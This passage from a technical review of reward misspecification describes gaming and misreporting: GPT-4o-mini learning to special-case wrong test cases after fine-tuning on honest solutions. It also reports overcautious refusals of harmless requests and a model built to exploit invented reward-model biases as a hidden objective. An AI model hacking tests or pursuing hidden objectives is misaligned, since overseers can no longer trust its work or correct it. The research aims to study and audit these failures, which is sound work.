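A persona thus gains if it earns more than the average and loses if it earns less. With only two personas, $r_1 - \bar{R} = w_2(r_1 - r_2)$ and $r_2 - \bar{R} = -w_1(r_1 - r_2)$. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

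$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{w_1}{w_2} = 2\,w_1 w_2\,(r_1 - r_2)$$

If persona 1 earns more, the right-hand side stays positive as long as both personas have any weight. The ratio therefore grows without limit, and $w_2$ shrinks towards zero. The paper proves that the same happens to every persona that earns less than the maximum, however many personas there are. The rewards that the personas would earn on other prompts don't appear in the equations. A KL penalty may not help, because training computes it only on the training prompts, so it doesn't penalise a change in behaviour under label B.

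By the same calculation, if two personas tie for the highest reward $r$, the difference between their $\eta$ values changes at the rate $(w_1 - w_2)(r - \bar{R})$, so the one with more weight at the start increases its lead.

This matters if the mixture includes a third persona, Carol, who answers correctly under both labels. Suppose that Alice and Bob each start with 45% of the weight and Carol with 10%, and that none of them ever answers wrongly by mistake. Carol and Alice earn the same reward in training on label A. But by the time Bob's weight has fallen to 1%, Alice's has risen to about 96% and Carol's has fallen to about 3%. Accuracy on label B has dropped from 55% to 4%, even though the mixture included Carol, who was always right, from the start. If Carol had started with more weight than Alice, she would have pulled ahead instead.

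The Gemma experiment had no equivalent of Carol, because supervised fine-tuning had given the model two ways to behave, both bad under one of the labels. There is no reason to expect an ordinary chatbot to treat the two labels differently, so it presumably starts out much more like Carol. The mechanism is a danger in RLHF mainly when the starting model already behaves differently in some recognisable kind of situation that training leaves out. Claude 4 may have been an example, if Kutasov and colleagues are right that it fell back on what it had learned from fiction when it had to act as an agent.

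### How far the construction stretches

The researchers describe their construction as deliberately simple and artificial, and they don't expect natural failures to look much like it. They also tried more realistic versions. One used reading comprehension and science questions as the two kinds of input, so it didn't need artificial labels. In another, one persona reasoned in English and the other in Chinese, and neither gave a name. Training on one kind of input still badly damaged performance on the other. But each version made only one or two aspects more realistic, and the researchers found it hard to combine these changes.

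The construction also works with a larger set of 20 personas, one for each way of choosing three of six labels to answer. After reinforcement learning on labels A, D and F, the model was right about 60% of the time on those three and never on the others. It had switched completely to the only persona that answered all three training labels.

Another version suggests that developers may not be able to fix such failures by retraining on recent data. Each question was labelled with a year, and each persona answered questions up to a certain year and refused later ones. The model started out mostly as the persona that stopped at 2024. Reinforcement learning on questions labelled 2025 shifted it to the persona that stopped at 2025 (81% of the time), and further training on 2026 shifted it to the one that stopped at 2026 (96%). Each round fixed the year it covered, but accuracy on 2027 remained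 at zero. Here, too, the mixture contained no persona that would answer questions from every year.

### Goals left over from earlier training

Language models are trained in several stages, so a policy can also contradict its latest reward because of something it learned earlier. Brown and Young (2026) studied this in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, using a setting simple enough to train hundreds of agents.

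Their agents moved through small mazes and earned a reward for reaching a goal object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Twelve agents trained on a single goal, and another 96 trained on one goal and then a second, which in a few cases was the same object. For a later part of the study, Brown and Young trained a further 190 agents, some of them in mazes that also contained a worthless second object. They then placed each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. They used 100 mazes for each of 276 pairs of objects, which included colours and shapes that the agent had never pursued.

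The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young used three quarters of the pairs to calculate a score for each object for each agent, much like a chess rating. For 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often. The agents behaved as though they had stable preferences about objects that had never earned them a reward.

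Goals from the first stage also persisted through the second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, compared with one trained only on the red cross. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for it, and the agent learned to value the new feature much less than it otherwise would have.

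Brown and Young explain this with a model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Training raises the goal's value only until the agent pursues it reliably. As a simplified example, suppose that all features start at 0 and that training raises the goal's features equally until the goal is worth 2. After training on a blue diamond, "blue" and "diamond" are worth 1 each.

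| Second goal | Blue | Diamond | Red | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red diamond | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

After the second stage with a red cross, the agent values blue diamonds and red crosses equally, although it has recently been rewarded only for red crosses. The second stage didn't lower the value of blue diamonds because its mazes contained none. A red diamond is already worth 1 when the second stage begins, so training adds only one more point, and "red" ends up with half a point instead of a whole one.

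The full model allows for some features being easier to learn than others, and shape usually mattered more than colour. With 57 fitted numbers for all 298 agents, it correctly predicted the preferred object 87.71% of the time. A version that used only the last stage of training was right 77.28% of the time, so an agent's earlier training matters. Ignoring the order of the stages made little difference (87.10%). Accuracy fell to 79.03% when Brown and Young left out how often the agents failed to reach either object.

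These percentages measure how predictable the agents were, not how often they contradicted their reward. Only 23 of the 276 pairs include an agent's latest goal, and in the other pairs the latest reward gives no basis for preferring either object. The study also used one type of network and one kind of maze, and trained each agent only once. It adds to the CoinRun findings by giving a reason to examine all of a policy's training when the policy acts against its reward model. The sycophancy that Yang and colleagues traced to earlier training stages could have persisted in a similar way.

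### Correct answers with suspect reasoning

In all these experiments, the test differed from training in some way. But *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025) describes a language model that learned to misbehave on the same kind of problem it had trained on, even though every training example ended in good behaviour.

The model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, had to write short programs. Each problem came with several test cases, one of which was wrong. For instance, a function that should return the smallest of three numbers might have a test that expects 20 for the inputs 10, 20 and 0. A correct program fails that test, but the model could pass it with a "hack" that treats those inputs as a special case.

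The researchers first told the model to pass the tests even if that required special-casing, and it hacked 28% of the time. They generated ten solutions per problem, kept only the honest ones, and checked those with a language model judge and by hand, which left 146 examples. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these examples in two ways, with the instruction to pass the tests and without it.

The model hacked less than before when they kept the instruction, but when they removed it, the model hacked significantly more on new problems of the same kind. The post shows the final rates only in a plot, but it reports that this training on honest solutions led to nearly as much hacking as ordinary training on only hacks. One commenter objected that the comparison is misleading because the ordinary training had kept the instruction and may mainly have taught the model to hack when told to.

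The likely cause is the reasoning that the model wrote before each program. Half of the training examples mentioned the test cases in their reasoning, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% pointed out that one was wrong. With the instruction removed, the model was learning to think about the tests without being asked. A reader of the post suggested that this has two opposing effects, which some invented numbers can illustrate:

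| | Considers hacking | Hacks if it considers it | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that rarely hacks, before | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| Model that rarely hacks, after | 60% | 25% | 15% |
| Model that often hacks, before | 90% | 80% | 72% |
| Model that often hacks, after | 90% | 25% | 22.5% |

The results for other models fit this explanation. The same examples made GPT-4o hack more but reduced hacking in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked a lot to begin with. In every model, removing the instruction led to more hacking than keeping it. The researchers did not try training on the programs without the reasoning, a test that would show more directly whether the reasoning is responsible.

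A reward model as accurate as the judge would have scored each of these hacks below an honest program, so the fine-tuned model would be acting against it. But the experiment used supervised fine-tuning on selected examples, not reinforcement learning, and ordinary training doesn't remove an instruction to cheat. The researchers say this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models hack today. They worry that any training that makes a model reason more about hacking could have the same effect, however accurately the reward model detects hacks.

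Ariana Azarbal, who ran the experiments, has since worked on a reversed version of the method. During reinforcement learning, the model responds to prompts that discourage misbehaviour, then trains on those responses as if the prompts had been more permissive. The aim is a policy that behaves well even when its instructions allow misbehaviour.

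## Can the reward that a policy follows be recovered and compared?

Brown and Young worked out what their maze agents valued by recording which objects the agents chose. Researchers can similarly infer the reward that a language model's behaviour seems to follow, then compare it with the reward model used in training. If the two rank responses to unfamiliar prompts differently, the policy has learned something that it would not have learned from training on those prompts with its reward model.

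The reward that a policy follows can be recovered fairly well on familiar prompts, where recovered rewards have agreed with known training rewards on about 85% of pairs. Comparing rewards would be most useful on unfamiliar prompts, but recovery is much less reliable there because many different rewards can explain the same behaviour.

### Reading a reward from the policy's probabilities

The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty can be solved for the reward:

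$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it makes no difference when comparing two of them. What remains is the implicit reward:

$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The implicit reward is positive if training made a response more likely and negative if training made it less likely. In the earlier example with two responses and $\beta = 1$, training lowered the probability of the worse response from 0.9 to 0.55 and raised that of the better one from 0.1 to 0.45. The implicit rewards are $\log(0.55/0.9) \approx -0.5$ and $\log(0.45/0.1) \approx 1.5$, so the gap is 2, the same as the reward model's. The implicit reward is higher for the better response, even though the policy still writes the worse one more often. Counting the policy's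 responses would therefore show many contradictions with the reward model. Comparing rewards avoids this because the formula divides out the reference model's probabilities.

No real policy is exactly optimal, so its implicit reward is the reward for which it would be optimal. The size of the differences in implicit reward between responses can be misleading, because they look tiny when $\beta$ is as small as Bai and colleagues' 0.001. But $\beta$ doesn't affect which of two responses has the higher implicit reward, so the rankings can still be compared.

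Direct preference optimisation (DPO) builds this formula into training. Rafailov and colleagues put the implicit reward into the Bradley–Terry formula in place of a reward model's score. For a preferred response A and a rejected response B, training then minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(A \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(B \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B \mid x)}\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

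An ordinary reward model trains on the same loss, with its own scores inside the brackets. A DPO policy is therefore also a reward model, so researchers can train both kinds on the same comparisons and test which is more accurate on new pairs.

### Two reward models from the same comparisons

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, ran this test with three language models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. They trained on one preference dataset at a time, then tested on held-out pairs from that dataset and on pairs from five others. The table shows accuracy averaged over the three language models.

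| Training data | Familiar pairs, implicit | Familiar pairs, separate | New datasets, implicit | New datasets, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 79.0% | 77.7% | 62.0% | 64.0% |
| HH-RLHF | 72.3% | 71.6% | 63.1% | 66.8% |
| UltraFeedback | 78.8% | 80.5% | 65.4% | 67.9% |

Implicit rewards and separate reward models were equally accurate overall on familiar pairs. On new datasets, both lost more than 10 points of accuracy on average. The implicit rewards lost about 3 points more than the separate reward models on average, and at most 7 points more. The separate reward model was more accurate in over 90% of the tests on new data, compared with 52% on familiar data.

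The extra loss depended on the datasets. When the 2-billion-parameter model had trained on HH-RLHF, its implicit reward was about 5 points behind the separate reward model on two chat datasets with different prompts and responses. The implicit reward was about 1 point ahead on two of the new datasets when the model had trained on Chatbot Arena instead. Lin and colleagues also tested new prompts and new responses separately, using news articles in place of Reddit posts in one test and answers from Llama 3 8B in the other. The separate reward model did better in both tests, though the paper gives these results only in a plot.

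Over all the new datasets, the separate reward model averaged 66.3% accuracy and the implicit reward averaged 63.5%. These averages aren't enough to calculate how often the separate model was right and the implicit reward wrong about the same pair. That share could be anywhere from 3% to 36%, and it would be 24% if the errors were independent. None of these figures is a contradiction rate, because the test used existing texts and not the policy's own responses.

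In a further experiment, which did use the policy's responses, Lin and colleagues trained a DPO policy for two more rounds on new prompts. In one version, the separate reward model picked the best and worst of the policy's responses, and in the other, the policy's implicit reward did. The policy's win rate against GPT-4, adjusted for length, rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the separate reward model, but only to 11.1% with the implicit reward. Both had learned from the same comparisons, so the separate reward model had learned something from them that the policy had not. This is indirect evidence that a policy can fall short of a reward model that is still useful on new prompts, but it comes from a single small model.

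### Why exact wording matters more to the policy

A DPO policy and a separate reward model can start from the same network and train on the same data with the same loss. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trace the difference between them to how each computes its score. The separate reward model uses the network's internal representation of the whole response, which largely reflects meaning. The DPO policy's implicit reward adds up the log-probabilities of the particular words. If training makes "Yes" more likely as the first word, at least one other word must become less likely, possibly "Sure", which means the same thing.

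They prove an extreme version of this for one-word responses, assuming the internal representations stay fixed. On words that never appeared in training, the implicit reward's accuracy stays at 50% however long training lasts. A separate reward model can do much better if its representations place words with similar meanings close together.

Razin and colleagues wrote four responses that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, then trained separate and implicit reward models to prefer the agreeing ones. Both kinds of model learned this preference perfectly on the training responses. On paraphrases of those responses, the separate models were right 100% of the time and the implicit ones about 2%. The implicit models did much worse than chance because training had shifted their rewards for the paraphrases in the wrong direction.

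The differences were smaller on real preference data. These are averages over six language models:

| Training data | Test pairs | Separate | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Familiar | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| | Responses paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Familiar | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| | Mathematics from RewardBench | 98.8% | 51.5% |
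| | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

After training on mathematics, the implicit rewards did no better than guessing on a different set of mathematics solutions. But after training on chat, rewording and translation lowered the accuracy of the separate reward models by 8.7 points, compared with 4.4 for the implicit ones. The separate models remained more accurate only because they started with a large lead. Lin and colleagues found a gap of less than 2 points on familiar UltraFeedback pairs, so some of that lead may come from the training settings.

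The implicit rewards also did 10 points better when the subject changed from chat to mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues don't explain why. Formatting may be part of the reason, since Wu and colleagues found that RewardBench's correct and incorrect mathematics solutions have different layouts, and a score that depends on exact words could pick up that difference. The results support the claim that a policy is more likely to go wrong when a familiar kind of response comes in different words, but not a general rule that policies generalise worse than reward models.

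### Ranking an answer correctly without writing it

Implicit rewards might also be weak because a policy has to learn to write good responses, which is harder than recognising them. Razin and colleagues found evidence against this explanation using a puzzle. Each prompt described a network of points, and a correct response listed every point in an order that formed a closed loop. On new networks, the implicit reward ranked correct loops above incorrect ones 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for the separate reward model, even though the policy never wrote a correct loop.

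They also prove that, in general, an implicit reward can score every correct answer higher than every wrong one by a margin of $\delta$ while the policy's chance of writing a correct answer grows by a factor of no more than $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\delta = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, the factor is about 7. If the reference model solves the puzzle once in a billion attempts, the policy may solve it only about seven times in a billion, even though its implicit reward scores every correct answer above every wrong one.

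Comparing rewards would therefore miss these failures, because the implicit reward would rank nearly every pair the same way as an accurate reward model, even though that model gave low scores to everything the policy wrote.

Something similar happens in ordinary chat. Chen and colleagues' measure compares a policy's probabilities for two responses without dividing by the reference model's, so a policy can score low even when its implicit reward is accurate. Most of the preference-trained models they tested scored below 60% on common datasets. The DPO models Zephyr 7B and Tülu 2 7B both scored 42%, about the same as Llama 2 7B Chat.

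They then tracked DPO training on HH-RLHF. When the held-out loss was lowest, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. The loss fell mainly because the policy became more confident about pairs it already ranked correctly.

Wrong rankings are hard to reverse because, as in the earlier condition for the optimal policy, the implicit reward has to outweigh the difference in the reference model's log-probabilities. If the better response is a few sentences longer, the reference model's log-probability for it could easily be 50 lower. With $\beta = 0.1$, the policy will then rank the pair correctly only if its implicit reward implies that at least 99.3% of people prefer the better response. If it implies 90%, the implicit reward is still higher for the better response, but the policy gives the worse response a higher probability.

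An implicit reward thus describes what training changed, not what the policy writes.

### Inferring a reward from behaviour alone

Calculating the implicit reward requires access to the probabilities of both the policy and its reference model. Inverse reinforcement learning needs only examples of behaviour. It assumes that the behaviour is directed at some reward and searches for one that would explain it. For a language model, researchers usually collect responses from before and after training and fit a scoring model that ranks the later ones higher.

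Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, tried this where they knew the answer. They used PPO to train two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to avoid toxic language. A toxicity classifier supplied the reward. They then fitted a scoring layer to recover it, and the recovered rewards classified 84.2% and 88.5% of test sentences correctly. (The abstract gives 85% as the highest figure.)

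They also trained new policies with the recovered rewards. For the smaller model, the original training had lowered the probability of toxic output from 12.4% to 6.7%, and the recovered reward lowered it to 6.2%. For the larger model, the original training had lowered it only from 23.7% to 22.2%, so the recovered reward had little effect to reproduce; it lowered the probability to 22.3%. The sentences used to fit the scoring layer also seem to have come from a dataset already labelled as toxic or non-toxic. If so, some of the accuracy reflects what the layer learned about toxicity from the labels rather than about the policy.

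Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, used a larger policy, Llama-2-7B, and five known reward models. For each prompt, their scoring model sees one response from the trained policy and four from the model it started as, and learns to pick out the trained policy's. The best possible scorer for this task assigns each response

$$\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \text{a constant for the prompt}$$

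which is the implicit reward divided by $\beta$. The method therefore estimates the same quantity as before, but from samples.

The recovered rewards agreed with the original reward models on 83.8% to 87.8% of pairs, depending on the reward model. When Beigi and colleagues trained new policies with the recovered rewards, GPT-4 chose the new policies' responses over the original policies' 46% to 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. They conclude that the recovered and original rewards are functionally equivalent.

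Their other measurements are less conclusive, because two policies can earn almost the same reward while still responding quite differently. In one comparison, the new policy achieved 94% of the original's improvement in reward. But its KL divergence from the original was 0.024, compared with 0.046 for a model with no preference training, so by that measure training with the recovered reward removed only about half of the difference.

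The disagreement on about 14% of pairs also limits what the method can detect. Suppose a recovered reward disagrees with the reward model on 14% of familiar pairs and 20% of unfamiliar ones. The policy might have departed from its reward model on the extra 6%, or the scoring model might be less accurate on unfamiliar text. The main experiments in *IR³* don't change the prompts, so they can't show which is more likely.

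The method is more clearly useful when the policy and reward model share a fault. Beigi and colleagues divided a recovered reward into separate features and looked for those that raised the scores of known bad responses. In an overcautious policy, these included stock refusals, hedging and phrases about safety. Penalising such features reduced refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, while the policy still refused about 90% of harmful ones. But the search needs roughly 100 to 500 examples of the fault, so someone must already have noticed it.

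### Many rewards explain the same behaviour

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, 2022) point out that several reward functions often fit the data equally well, even with unlimited data. Joselowitz and colleagues saw this among the 60 versions of the recovered reward that their training produced, one after each pass. Eight of the good versions classified toxicity about equally well, but some mainly penalised toxic sentences while others mainly rewarded harmless ones.

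That ambiguity may be harmless on familiar inputs, but it matters when the inputs change. In CoinRun's training levels, a reward for touching the coin and a reward for reaching the end wall explain an agent's behaviour equally well. Their predictions differ only after someone moves the coin. Watching the agent in the new levels would show which reward fits better, but by then the experimenter has seen the behaviour that the recovered reward was supposed to predict.

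For agents, random outcomes add another kind of ambiguity. Suppose an action leads to outcome A half the time and outcome B the other half. A reward of 1 for either outcome has the same average as a reward of 2 for A and 0 for B, so both explain the same choices. If A becomes 90% likely in a new environment, the action is worth 1 under the first reward and 1.8 under the second. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves more generally that if the data can't distinguish between such rewards and the odds change in enough situations, the recovered reward is "essentially unconstrained in the deployment environment".

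Observing experts in two different environments can narrow the set of possible rewards, sometimes to a single reward up to a constant. But *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example in which this fails because the experts are only approximately optimal under the recovered reward. That reward explains the experts' behaviour well in both environments but produces very poor behaviour in a third.

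Developers have access to the policy's probabilities, so for single responses they can calculate the implicit reward directly on an unfamiliar prompt instead of extrapolating from familiar ones. For a given $\beta$, only the constant for each prompt remains unknown.

An outside auditor who has only samples can at least measure how uncertain the inferred reward is. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) infer a range of plausible rewards instead of a single one. They start by assuming that every feature of a response could matter, then narrow the range as they compare more responses from before and after training. They flag the inferred reward as untrustworthy on prompts where the plausible rewards conflict.

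The earlier shoplifting example shows how this helps. If all the observed prompts are innocent, an auditor might estimate the weight on informativeness as 2, give or take 0.2, but know only that the weight on harmfulness is 0, give or take 3. The single best estimate would favour the shoplifting tips over a refusal by 2 points. Across the range, about 75% of plausible rewards favour the tips and 25% favour refusing. The auditor can't tell from this calculation which group is right, but knows to test that prompt directly.

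### A model that follows reward models' supposed biases

In one experiment, a policy learned a general rule of doing whatever reward models are said to favour, including things its own training had never rewarded. This is the opposite of the worry discussed so far, that a policy learns too little of its reward. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic first built such a model in 2025 to test teams of auditors, and described it in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the work with Llama 3.3 70B in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*.

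They first trained the model on invented documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to responses that end with film recommendations or to recipes that include chocolate. *Split Personality Training* (2026), which uses the same model, calls the biases fictional and says outside reviewers can't detect them from the model's outputs alone.

Sheshadri and colleagues then trained the model with DPO. They sampled several responses to each prompt and used a language model to count how many of the biases each response catered to. The model was trained to prefer the responses with the highest counts to those with the lowest. This training covered 46 of the biases. They held out five others by removing any example in which one of the five was relevant.

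They wrote 100 test prompts for each of the five held-out biases and for five of the trained ones. DPO made the model exploit both groups of biases more often, though the post shows the rates only in a plot. Supervised fine-tuning on the high-scoring responses alone did not generalise to the held-out biases in the same way.

The model could have learned 46 separate habits, or it could have learned to do whatever the documents said reward models like. Both explanations fit its behaviour in training equally well, but only the second predicts that DPO would also increase the held-out biases. If a real reward model had all these biases, this policy would make mistakes that the reward model scores highly but that training had never reinforced, so the reward misspecification would spread to new inputs.

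The researchers designed the model to behave this way, so its behavior isn't evidence that ordinary RLHF produces such policies. The documents listed what to exploit, and the training used no real reward model. An ordinary policy gets no such list, although its training text probably includes some discussion of reward models and their known faults.

The test would work on ordinary policies, though. A developer could list several rewards that would explain a policy's behaviour in training, including the actual reward model, and look for prompts on which different responses score highest under each. The policy's responses to those prompts would show which reward describes it best, and whether that is the reward model it was trained on.
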